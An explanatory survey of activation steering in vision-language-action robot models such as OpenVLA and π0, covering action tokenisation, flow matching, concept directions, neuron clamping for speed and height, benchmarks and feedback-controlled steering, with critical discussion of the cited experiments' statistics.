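# Concept directions and activation steering inside vision-language-action models

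## How vision-language-action models work and what it means to steer one

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "put the cup on the plate". Engineers start with a vision-language model, which can already describe pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control. The original model, called the backbone, contributes what it learned about objects and words from web data. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, a 2023 model that output robot movements as if they were words.

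Activation steering changes what a VLA model does while it runs, without changing its weights. A researcher alters the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, to make the robot arm move more slowly, for example, or lift an object higher. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method for doing this to VLA models and tested it in simulation and on a physical arm. Steering is attractive because VLA models lack the explicit speed and path settings that an engineer can change in a conventional robot controller, and retraining them takes new demonstrations.

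### One control step in OpenVLA

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model with seven billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot episodes. At each control step, the model takes one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, turn patches of the image into vectors. SigLIP mostly captures the meaning of what is in view, and DINOv2 adds finer spatial detail. A small projector network maps these vectors into the space the language model uses for words. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, then processes the image patches and the words of the instruction as one sequence.

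Llama 2 can output only tokens from its vocabulary, so the OpenVLA team represented arm movements as tokens. Each movement has seven components: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. To exclude outliers, the team used only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data for each component, and divided it into 256 bins of equal width. It then replaced the last 256 entries in Llama's vocabulary, which text needs least, with action tokens, each standing for a bin number. The model generates seven action tokens in turn, one per component. Software converts them back into numbers, the arm moves, and the camera takes the next picture. On a single consumer graphics card, this cycle repeats about six times a second.

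On a scale from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide, so an error of one bin barely changes the arm's movement, while an error of fifty bins shifts that component of the action by a fifth of its range. The training loss treats both errors alike because next-token prediction scores only the probability of the correct token. The model has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

### Action chunks and flow matching

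Generating one movement per image is slow, so later designs generate an action chunk, a short run of future movements, from each image. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) adapts OpenVLA in this way and names the result OpenVLA-OFT. The backbone receives empty placeholders for the future movements, and all positions exchange information in both directions, so the model can generate the whole chunk in a single pass. A small network at the end turns the backbone's final activations directly into continuous numbers instead of bins, and training minimises the average absolute difference between these numbers and the demonstrated movements. In the paper's simulated tests, a chunk covers eight time steps, or 56 numbers. The average success rate on the LIBERO benchmark rose from 76.5% for the original OpenVLA to 97.1%, and the model produced movements 26 times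 as fast.

π0-FAST keeps action tokens but compresses them. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, take one second of movement and apply a discrete cosine transform to each component, the same operation that JPEG uses on images. It rewrites the movement as a sum of slow and fast waves. Rounding sets most of the small waves to zero, and byte-pair encoding, a compression method familiar from language models, merges common combinations into single tokens. On data from the DROID robot platform a one-second chunk needs 29 tokens on average, where OpenVLA's scheme needs 105. Interpretation becomes harder in exchange. A π0-FAST token stands for a pattern across a whole second and possibly across several components, so no one can read "two centimetres up" off a single token.

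π0, the model from the company Physical Intelligence on which π0-FAST builds, does without a vocabulary of movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, join two transformers. The backbone is PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion parameters. Its language part has 18 layers and a width of 2,048, which means that each layer passes on 2,048 numbers per token position. Beside it runs an action expert of about 300 million parameters, also with 18 layers but only 1,024 wide. The images and the instruction go through PaliGemma, while the robot's joint angles and the movements under construction go through the action expert. The two meet only in the attention layers, where the expert takes in information from the backbone and sends none back.

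The expert builds a chunk of 50 movements by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind image generators. Let $A$ be the chunk that a human demonstrator produced and $\epsilon$ a chunk of random noise. During training the network receives blends of the two,

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement). As $\tau$ grows, the blend changes at the constant rate $A - \epsilon$, and the network learns to predict that rate from the blend and the observation. (Black and colleagues print the target as $\epsilon - A$, which has the wrong sign for their own generation rule.) To act, the model starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps,

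$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o),$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $o$ the observation. If one component starts at −0.5 and its proper value is 0.3, a perfect prediction is 0.8 at every step, and ten additions of 0.08 carry it there. The robot then executes part of the chunk without consulting the camera: 16 movements, or 0.8 seconds, on the slower arms, and 25 movements, or half a second, on the faster ones.

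This division affects where a researcher can intervene. The backbone runs once per chunk and the expert runs ten times, so a vector added in the expert is applied at each of the ten steps. A direction from the backbone cannot be added in the expert because its 2,048 entries do not match the size of the expert's activations. A change in the expert also cannot alter how the backbone processes the current image.

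π0.5 has the same two transformers and a different training history. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, first train the backbone to produce text and FAST tokens, for 280,000 steps. The action expert joins in a second stage of 80,000 steps and generates the movements that the robot executes. The joint angles now enter the backbone as text. In its full form the model also writes itself a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", before it moves.

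| Model | Backbone | Form of the output | Span of one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | seven action tokens with 256 bins each | one time step |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | continuous numbers in a single pass | eight time steps on LIBERO |
| π0-FAST | PaliGemma, 3 billion parameters | about 30 compressed action tokens per arm | one second |
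| π0 and π0.5 | PaliGemma plus an action expert | continuous numbers by flow matching | 50 time steps |

Most steering experiments used these models, which are no longer the newest. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), an interpretability study, uses both the older π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a recent Nvidia model. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (September 2026) cites other recent systems such as Xiaomi-Robotics-0, X-VLA and StarVLA-α. The general design has changed more slowly. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), recent VLA models mostly combine a backbone of two to four billion parameters with a component that generates movements through diffusion, flow matching or tokens. Even so, a direction from one model's activation space has no meaning in another's, so researchers have to find it again for each new model.

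### Directions in the residual stream

Inside a transformer every token position has a vector of activations, and each layer adds a contribution to that vector instead of replacing it. Sun, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ROCKET*, write this for a VLA backbone as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l),$$

where $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$ and $F_l(h_l)$ is what the layer computes from it. The running sum is the residual stream. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 8 is therefore still present at layer 12, unless a layer in between cancels it.

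A concept direction is a direction in this space that tracks or controls something a person can name, such as "slow" or "up". If $v$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the amount of the concept at a given position is

$$s = v \cdot h.$$

Steering is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store many concepts as directions, though a concept may need more than one. Häon and colleagues use value vectors from the model's weights as their directions, while other groups derive directions from recorded activations.

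A linear probe is one way to do that. The researcher records activations together with a known quantity $y$, such as the height of the gripper, and fits

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b.$$

An accurate probe shows that the quantity is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Grant and colleagues fit a probe for each component of movement, then test whether the model uses it by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. A probe used for steering must also match the scale of the model's activations. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) fits its probes to standardised activations, so it has to divide each weight by the standard deviation of the matching activation before adding the result to the model's activations.

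Activation steering in its simplest form adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and the direction for "fast" is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The reading for "fast" is $0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.8 \cdot 1 = 2$. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ changes the vector to $(3.2, 2.6)$ and raises the reading to 4. The reading along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $v$, stays at 1. Steering changes the reading for any concept whose direction is not at right angles to $v$. For example, if the model uses the direction $(1, 0)$ for "left", that reading rises from 2 to 3.2, and the arm may drift to the left as it speeds up.

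Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without labels. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, train a small network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i c_i f_i, \qquad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mh + b).$$

The $f_i$ are the dictionary's directions, or sparse features, and $c_i$ is the strength of each one at that moment. The function ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the $c_i$, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. Grant and colleagues instead keep only the 64 largest $c_i$ and set the rest to zero. A person can then name a sparse feature by looking at the moments when it is active. Raising $c_i$ by some amount is the same as adding that multiple of $f_i$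 to the activation, so every sparse feature is also a candidate for steering.

Both techniques come from research on language models. Cunningham and colleagues developed their autoencoders on small text models, and Grant and colleagues credit steering vectors to Turner and colleagues (2023) and Rimsky and colleagues (2024), who worked on text.

### Why robots are harder to steer than text models

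The effects of steering are harder to judge in a VLA model than in a language model. A reader can tell whether a steered sentence has become more polite, but a VLA model outputs numbers that control a robot arm, and a single set of them rarely shows whether the arm has become more careful. Directions are also harder to name. In a language model, a researcher can compare a direction with the vocabulary and list the words it makes more likely. This still works in the backbones of OpenVLA and π0-FAST, but the action expert of π0 has no vocabulary to compare with.

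Movements also leave less room for error than prose, where many different words can work. Grant and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, one layer at a time, and the success rate fell to 0% at every layer except the last. They attribute this to the bins, because a small error in the activations is enough to put an action token in the wrong bin.

The robot also works in closed loop, so each movement changes the next camera image. If steering adds an unwanted millimetre to the left at each step, then at six steps a second the arm is six centimetres off after ten seconds, unless the model corrects the error. Errors of about that size can make these models fail. When Grant and colleagues moved a basket by five centimetres, a policy that had reliably put a can of soup into it dropped the can on the floor. Action chunks help somewhat because the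 model makes fewer separate decisions in which errors can build up, but the arm can't respond to new camera images until it finishes a chunk. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, without feedback, stronger steering effects come with lower task success, and that adjusting the intervention during the attempt eases this trade-off.

Finally, every data point requires a rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task. For π0.5, Black and colleagues usually ran ten per task and policy on real robots. Some lasted several minutes, and they had to discard others when the hardware failed. Ten rollouts give little information about small effects. After eight successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Simulated rollouts are far easier to run, and Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000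 rollouts, nearly all of them simulated.

### LIBERO and DROID

The usual simulated benchmark is *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). It has 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations for each. Steering studies mostly use four suites of ten tasks. In Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but the scene contains two identical bowls and the robot must identify the right one by its location. In Object, each task has a different item to pick up. Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes only what the robot should do with them. Long, also known as LIBERO-10, consists of longer tasks. The simulator determines success automatically by checking conditions such as "the bowl is on the plate".

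A high score on LIBERO is weaker evidence than it looks. Sun and colleagues reached 98.5% in February 2026, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Some suites barely test whether the model follows instructions. When Grant and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, it still completed 96% of the Object tasks, but only 12% of the Goal tasks. They also cite tests by Zhou and colleagues (2025) in which moving objects slightly cut the success rate to 0% for OpenVLA and π0, and to at most 38% for π0.5. A steering method that works on LIBERO has therefore only been shown to work in scenes the model has nearly memorized.

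DROID, the closest thing to a standard for physical robots, is both a dataset and the equipment used to collect it. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) collected 76,000 successful demonstrations, about 350 hours, in 564 scenes. Thirteen institutions used the same equipment: a Franka Panda arm with seven joints on a movable desk, two cameras on tripods and a third on the wrist. The arm received 15 commands a second. The variety made the data hard to learn from. The OpenVLA team dropped DROID for the last third of training because the model kept predicting its action tokens poorly. Pertsch and colleagues then trained the first DROID policy that handled simple tasks in unfamiliar rooms without extra training.

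That policy made steering experiments on real hardware much easier. A laboratory with the standard equipment can download a working model and steer it immediately, whereas Häon and colleagues had to collect demonstrations and fine-tune π0-FAST for their own arm, a UR5. Three of the six earlier steering studies that Grant and colleagues list used DROID hardware.

### What the control experiments rule out

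If a robot arm slows down after a researcher adds a "slow" direction to the model's activations, the cause could be general disruption, since adding a large enough vector in any direction may make the movements feeble or hesitant. A random-direction control tests for this by adding a random vector of the same length in the same places. If the arm slows down just as much, the "slow" label doesn't explain the slowdown. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), a study of text models, uses this control and matches the length separately at every token position.

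This test is fairly easy to pass. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically overlaps with any given direction by only about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.02. A random push of length 2 would therefore change the reading for "fast" by about 0.04, compared with 2 in the two-dimensional example. Passing the test shows that the choice of direction matters, but the direction's name may still be wrong. For example, a direction that stands for heavy objects could also slow the arm. Häon and colleagues use a somewhat stricter version, strengthening randomly chosen value vectors from the model itself.

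A prompt control changes the instruction instead of the activations, for instance by adding the word "slow". It tests whether steering can do anything that rewording the instruction cannot. If the prompt works equally well, steering has no practical advantage, although it may still reveal how the model produces slow movements. Häon and colleagues ran this control, the random control, and unmodified runs to measure the arm's normal speed and lifting height. A failed prompt is weak evidence if the experimenters tried only one phrasing, and even weaker if the training instructions never mentioned speed.

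## Speed and height neurons in OpenVLA and π0-FAST

The first method for steering VLA models works on single neurons in the backbone. Häon and colleagues suspected that neurons for words like "slow" and "low" remain after engineers train a vision-language model to output movements. If so, strengthening them might make the arm move slowly or stay low. Finding these neurons takes no robot data, because researchers can read a neuron's meaning from the model's weights. Sparse autoencoders are better at separating mixed concepts, but training one takes much more data, and robot data is scarce.

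### Reading a neuron's meaning from its weights

Every transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split the feed-forward part into the contributions of its neurons. Neuron $i$ compares the incoming vector $x$ with a stored vector $k_i$ and computes an activation

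$$m_i = f(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. The layer then multiplies the list of activations by a weight matrix $W$ that has one row per neuron. If $v_i$ is row $i$, the output is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = mW = \sum_i m_i v_i.$$

The activation $m_i$ changes with every input, while the row $v_i$, the neuron's value vector, stays fixed after training. OpenVLA and π0-FAST compute $m_i$ from two stored vectors per neuron, but the sum has the same form. OpenVLA's Llama 2 backbone has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers, which gives about 352,000 value vectors.

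The layer adds this sum to the residual stream. A value vector therefore has the same size as the backbone's final activations, and a researcher can put it through the last step of the model, which turns those activations into tokens. That step gives each token $w$ a score by taking the dot product with the token's embedding $e_w$. Neuron $i$ contributes

$$m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$$

to that score. The model converts scores to probabilities with an exponential, so the neuron multiplies the token's weight by $\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$ before the model rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Suppose $e_w \cdot v_i$ is 0.3 for the word "slow". An activation of 2 makes the weight of "slow" about 1.8 times as large, and an activation of 10 makes it about 20 times as large. Sorting the vocabulary by $e_w \cdot v_i$ lists the words that the neuron promotes, and this takes no run of the model at all.

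To check whether such lists mean anything, Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns shared by at least four of the top 30 tokens of each value vector. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the students assigned 37% of the top tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. The lists were also useful for steering, as raising the activations of ten value vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

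A VLA model never outputs the word "slow", so making that word more likely has no effect by itself. The arm slows down only if later layers convert the signal into different action tokens, or if the same neuron also promotes certain action tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* warns that tools designed for text models can produce plausible numbers on VLA models even when those numbers no longer mean what they did in text models. A neuron's word list is therefore only a reason to test whether the neuron changes the arm's movement.

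### What survives robot training

Häon and colleagues first examined whether word neurons survive training on robot data. They drew ten value vectors at random from each of PaliGemma's 18 layers and from each layer of the VLA model built on it, then applied the rule of four tokens in thirty. Recognisable patterns were about equally common in both models. In PaliGemma, one neuron in layer 14 has the tokens "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". In the VLA model, a neuron in layer 15 has "tough", "strength" and "strong", and one in layer 18 has first names such as Javier, Jorge and Alberto.

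A neuron's survival through robot training is weak evidence that the model uses it. Putting toys in baskets doesn't require names like "Javier", and the neuron for names may persist because nothing in the robot data caused it to change. The same could be true of the "slow" neuron. The comparison also lacks the random vectors that Geva and colleagues included, so some of the patterns in both models may be coincidences that a patient reader would find in any list of thirty tokens.

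Häon and colleagues then counted action tokens among the top 100 tokens of each value vector. In both OpenVLA and the PaliGemma-based model, action tokens were most common in the last layer but made up at least a few percent in every layer. They estimate that robot training repurposed less than a quarter of the neurons to predict actions. They conclude that the model works on its movements from the first layer, rather than switching cleanly from understanding the task to controlling the arm. This conclusion is shaky for early layers, because many later layers transform what an early neuron adds before the model converts the result into tokens.

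A third comparison tested how fine-tuning π0-FAST on DROID, to adapt it to a particular robot, changed how often each token appeared in the top 100 lists. Nearly all of the most significant changes were in action tokens. The original model used them fairly evenly, while the fine-tuned one used some more than others. The 200 most common words in DROID's instructions became only 1.2 times as frequent on average. Word neurons found in a general model therefore have a good chance of surviving when a laboratory adapts the model to its own robot arm. They may not have the same effect on movement, however, because Häon and colleagues report that the meaning of a value vector can shift between models and tasks.

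### Grouping neurons and clamping them

For the robot experiments, the team searched the top ten tokens of every value vector for keywords and took the six vectors in which the keywords appeared most often. The keywords were "low" for the "low" group, "slow" and "safe" for the "slow" group, and "fast" and "risk" for the "fast" group.

For part of the simulation work they grouped neurons automatically. They took the five tokens that each value vector promotes most and averaged the embeddings of these tokens, weighted by probability:

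$$s_i = \sum_{w \in \text{top 5}} p_i(w)\, e_w.$$

An algorithm then grouped neurons whose averages pointed in similar directions, with 10, 20 or 40 neighbours per group. To find neurons for "up", the team chose the group whose centre was closest to the embedding of the word "up".

| Model | Neuron | Group | Among its top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 73159 | slow | slow, slowest, calm, calmer |
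| π0-FAST | 234025 | slow | slow, slowly, four action tokens |
| π0-FAST | 242252 | slow | safe, safely, safety |
| π0-FAST | 5674 | low | low, lower, lows |
| π0-FAST | 230595 | low | low, medium, high |
| π0-FAST | 275165 | high | high, yüksek, hoog, 高 |
| π0-FAST | 239787 | fast | risk, risks, riesgo |
| OpenVLA | 287766 | up | up, Up, UP |
| OpenVLA | 153784 | up | up, the action token for a movement of 0.428 |
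| OpenVLA | 263704 | up | up, Down |

Some of these neurons clearly represent more than a string of letters. Neuron 275165, for example, promotes "high" in English, Turkish, Dutch and Chinese. Others are ambiguous. Neuron 230595 seems to represent a level on a scale, whether low, medium or high, so strengthening it may not lower anything. Half of the neurons in the "slow" group are "safe" neurons, so the group's effects can't be attributed to slowness alone. Neurons 234025 and 153784 promote both a word and particular action tokens, so they can affect the arm's movements directly.

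To steer, Häon and colleagues clamp the group $S$. They replace the activation of each neuron in it with the same fixed number:

$$\tilde m_i = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i \in S \\ m_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Subtracting the normal output from the steered one gives the change in the residual stream,

$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in S} (\alpha - m_i)\, v_i.$$

Clamping a neuron to $\alpha = 10$ adds 9 times its value vector if its normal activation is 1, and nothing if its activation is already 10. Adding a fixed vector instead makes the same change every time. A clamped neuron's activation also no longer depends on the camera image or the instruction.

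### Speed and "up" neurons in simulation

The simulated experiments used OpenVLA on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long. The team picked "fast" and "slow" groups of 10 or 20 neurons by hand, clamped them at strengths from 2 to 20, and ran ten rollouts per task for each setting. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group, and 148.54% further in the most extreme setting.

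This figure compares two steered conditions, so it doesn't show whether the "fast" neurons sped the arm up, the "slow" neurons slowed it down, or both. It also leaves out task success, and an arm can cover a lot of distance by swinging wildly past its target.

Häon and colleagues report effect sizes (the difference divided by its standard deviation) that vary widely between settings, from −0.091 to 1.419. A value above 0.8 conventionally counts as large, while the negative value means that the "slow" group moved slightly further in at least one comparison. All ten comparisons still reached p < 0.001. If the team calculated effect sizes from paired differences, an effect of −0.091 would need about 1,300 pairs to reach that level, but each setting had only 100 rollouts. The test may therefore have treated individual time steps as independent observations, which they aren't, because each step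 of a rollout begins where the last one ended. The average difference is large enough to take seriously, but the p-values add little evidence for it.

In a second experiment, the team tested where in the model the "up" neurons have their effect. They ran the automatic grouping separately on the first half of OpenVLA's layers, on the second half and on all of them. The average displacement was 0.007 for the early group, 0.086 for the late group and 0.098 for the group from all layers. The last two are nearly equal because nine of the ten "up" neurons that Häon and colleagues list for the whole model are in the second half, so the two conditions clamp largely similar neurons. The near-zero effect of the early group may mean that early layers don't control upward movement, or that the word lists describe early neurons poorly.

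The paper reports these figures as displacement along the Y axis, but height in LIBERO is the Z coordinate. If Y refers to the simulator's Y axis, the "up" neurons moved the arm sideways, and the experiment shows that these neurons influence movement, but not that they represent "up".

### Height and speed on a UR5 arm

For the physical tests, Häon and colleagues ran π0-FAST on a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. They recorded the demonstrations by joystick and fine-tuned a separate model for each of two tasks.

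In the height task, the robot picks up a toy penguin and puts it in a basket. Across 75 demonstrations, the operator carried the penguin low, at medium height or high, 25 times each. In the speed task, the robot places a toy seal on a blue or white plate. The team recorded 20 demonstrations for each combination of plate and speed (slow, medium or fast), 120 in all. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, and every penguin demonstration had the same label, "place penguin in basket".

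The team clamped six neurons at a strength of 10 and compared the result with three controls: the unmodified model, six randomly chosen value vectors at the same strength, and a changed instruction such as "low place penguin in basket". They ran ten rollouts per condition. They measured height as the highest point the gripper reached and speed as the average distance between consecutive predicted positions.

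In the ten-rollout comparison, the "low" group produced the lowest trajectories and the "slow" group the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" groups and the random neurons differed little from the unmodified model. Adding words to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. Clips on Häon and colleagues' project page for the paper, however, appear to show the "high" and "fast" groups making the arm move higher and faster.

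The speed result is weaker evidence than the height result because the steered model never controlled the arm. At each point, the team computed every condition's predictions from the same camera images, then executed only the unmodified model's movement. This clean comparison shows that the "slow" neurons shorten the movements the model proposes, but not what happens when a robot carries out those movements and the model has to continue from the resulting images. The arm might finish the task more slowly, or it might creep towards the seal and stall. Häon and colleagues warn that a group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and only a closed-loop test would distinguish the two.

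In the height task, the robot did execute the steered movements, so "low" is the only concept the paper shows working in closed loop on a physical arm. The paper presents ten rollouts per condition as box plots, without a statistical test or a success rate.

The random control is also less strict than it appears, because the "low" group may have changed the activations more than the random group did at the same strength. Six vectors of equal length add up to a vector about 2.4 times as long as one of them if their directions are unrelated, but six times as long if they all point the same way. Neurons that promote the same word probably point in similar directions. The team also used only one random group throughout. However, the "high" group is a good substitute control because it has the same number of neurons, and their directions are presumably just as similar. It left the height near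 normal, so the size of the change alone is unlikely to explain why the penguin stayed low.

The prompt control is also weak. "Low place penguin in basket" is ungrammatical, and fine-tuning used the same sentence throughout, so the model may have learned to ignore the text.

### Choosing among demonstrated behaviours

Häon and colleagues deliberately varied height and speed in the demonstrations so that there would be something to steer. Steering may therefore only select among behaviours the model has already copied. After fine-tuning, the same image and instruction can lead to a low, medium or high path. A model trained to predict the next action token spreads its probability over all three, so a small intervention is enough to change which one it follows. Closed-loop control then reinforces the effect, because once the gripper is low, the camera image resembles the low demonstrations,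 and the model would tend to stay low even without steering.

This account also explains the failures. If the unmodified model already tends towards the high and fast demonstrations, there are no higher ones for the "high" neurons to select. Häon and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may already treat its normal trajectory as high and fast. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) later reported the same imbalance in π0.5. Steering with value vectors kept the lift below 10 centimetres in about 74% of simulated rollouts but never raised it above 20 centimetres.

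A rival explanation is that the neurons are at different depths, since a change in an earlier layer has more layers in which to take effect. PaliGemma has 16,384 neurons per layer. If the team numbered them layer by layer, all the "high" and "fast" neurons are in layers 15 to 17, while the "low" group includes one in layer 1 and the "slow" group includes two, in layers 5 and 7. Changing early neurons had almost no effect in the OpenVLA experiment, which is evidence against this explanation, but that experiment used a different model and concept.

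A decisive test would be to fine-tune on medium-height demonstrations alone and then clamp the "low" neurons. If the arm still went lower, steering would have produced a motion the demonstrations lacked. The LIBERO result comes closer to such a test because nobody deliberately varied the speed of those demonstrations, although the human operators who recorded them don't all move at the same speed.

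Nothing in the fine-tuning data connected the word "low" with a low path. The model must have learned the connection in earlier training, on web data or on other robots, and retained it well enough for steering to pick out the right third of the new demonstrations. Even if steering only selects among demonstrated behaviours, that would be useful to an engineer who has a mixed, unlabelled dataset and wants the cautious version of a task. The result would not assure an engineer that steering can make the arm move more slowly than any demonstrator did.

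### The same method on other robots

An attempt to repeat the method on different hardware failed. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes tests in which π0.5 had to move a Mobile ALOHA arm towards red or yellow chips on a table. The experimenters gave the neutral instruction "Approach the chips" and clamped six backbone neurons for "red" or for "yellow" at a strength of 10, with ten rollouts per condition. The results overlapped with those for six random vectors, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

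The failure doesn't directly contradict the UR5 result. The colour neurons had to change which object the robot went to, whereas the "low" neurons changed the path to a fixed goal. The instruction also had an advantage this time because the robot's usual prompts named the colours. The most important difference may be the model, since a change in π0.5's backbone affects the movements only through the action expert.

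Clamping neurons in the backbone can still have some effect when a separate network generates the movement. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, tested this on DualVLN, a navigation model that produces motion with a diffusion network. The backbone's neurons for "forward", "left" and "right" had survived training, although DualVLN expresses directions as arrow symbols. Strengthening "forward" neurons while suppressing "turn" neurons increased forward moves by 3.2% and reduced left turns by 19.3%, but reduced right turns by only 0.8%. Strengthening "left" and suppressing "right" produced 7.8% more left turns and 3% fewer right turns. These changes all have the expected sign, but they come from only five episodes, and all except the drop in left turns are small.

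### Adjusting the strength during the rollout

All these experiments use a steering strength fixed in advance. But steering that helps while the arm carries a cup can hurt when the cup has to go into a microwave. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, from June 2026, introduces CTRL-STEER, which adjusts the strength at every step. The paper's theoretical justification is that OpenVLA sees one image at a time, so it can't compute its own speed within a single pass, and no neuron can represent speed the way one might represent height. Feedback about speed does have to come from outside the model, but a neuron can still slow the arm by shrinking each predicted movement, whether or not the model can perceive speed.

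The simpler version uses a PID controller, the standard feedback rule in engineering, which also keeps a car at a set speed. At each step $t$ it measures the error $e_t$, the gap between the target and the current value, and sets

$$\alpha_t = K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_{\tau \le t} e_\tau + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1}).$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to errors that persist, and the third to sudden changes. Their gains are 4, 0.5 and 1, and the controller keeps $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 20. The height target is twice the gripper's starting height, and the speed target is 30 centimetres per second. If the gripper is at 1 metre and the target is 2 metres, the first term contributes 4, and the second adds 0.5 for every further step at that error.

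The second version replaces the formula with a small policy trained by reinforcement learning, through trial and error with rewards for height or speed and for completing the task. The policy sets a separate strength for each of ten neurons based on their activations, the latest changes in those activations, the previous strengths and the time elapsed. The arm's measured height or speed affects the reward but isn't an input, so the policy can't respond directly when the arm is too low.

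The choice of neurons is a weak point because it can group together neurons for opposite directions, and the PID controller gives them all the same strength. The search starts from six words, "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", and keeps the ten neurons that best match them after a manual check.

On X-VLA, a different VLA model, steering at a fixed strength of 20 lowered the success rate on LIBERO-Goal tasks from 59% to 25%. With PID, the success rate was 60%, but the main measure of height rose only from 161.58 to 183.35. The learned controller raised it to 400.33, also at 60% success.

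That measure is the area above a threshold height, added up over the whole rollout, so it grows when the arm goes higher or takes longer. Most likely the steered arms spent more time above the threshold without rising any higher. Under the learned controller, the average height fell slightly, from 1.041 to 1.037 metres, and the 95th percentile fell from 1.140 to 1.123. The fixed strength of 20 had the largest area, 626.74, but the lowest average height.

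The main experiments used OpenVLA on all four LIBERO suites, with 20 rollouts per task. The results below are averaged over the suites.

| Steering strength | Success, height test | Area above height threshold | Success, speed test | Average speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 96.2 | 71.4% | 14.2 |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8% | 91.5 | 71.6% | 14.4 |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 101.6 | 57.9% | 14.1 |
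| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 106.7 | 1.9% | 12.3 |
| PID | 71.0% | 97.7 | 72.5% | 14.3 |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 96.1 | 76.1% | 14.2 |

Both controllers avoid the drop in success rate seen at a fixed strength of 20, but they barely steer. Neither changed the average speed by more than 0.1 centimetres per second, and the average height changed by no more than 3 centimetres in any suite. In the height test, a fixed strength of 10 did slightly better than PID on both success and area. The controller gains may be part of the reason the steering is so weak. If the controller measures speed in metres per second, the gap between 14 and 30 centimetres per second gives a starting strength below 1.

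A fixed strength of 20 also failed to make the robot move faster. It lowered the average speed from 14.2 to 12.3 centimetres per second, and nearly every rollout failed. These neurons show no clear trade-off between steering and success on LIBERO because no setting produced much steering.

The learned controller's higher success rate should also be read cautiously. With 800 rollouts per condition, the 2.5-point gain in the height test is within the range expected from chance, and the 4.7-point gain in the speed test is barely outside it. The experimenters also trained a separate controller for each task and rewarded it for success, so it may have learned to correct OpenVLA's mistakes on that task. The gain in the speed test depended on starting the training from the PID controller's steering strengths. Without that start, the average success rate was 71%, no better than without steering.

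The best evidence for feedback comes from a smaller experiment on pick-and-place tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulator that recreates real robot scenes. Without steering, OpenVLA averaged 16.93 centimetres per second, with 40% success. A fixed strength of 20 raised the speed to 25.18 but cut success to 14.9%. The learned controller raised the speed by about a quarter, to 21.38, and success to 48.9%. PID reached 18.90 with 45.8% success. For height, a fixed strength of 20 increased the area from 39 to about 48 but cut success to 12.5%. Both controllers matched that area and kept success above 45%.

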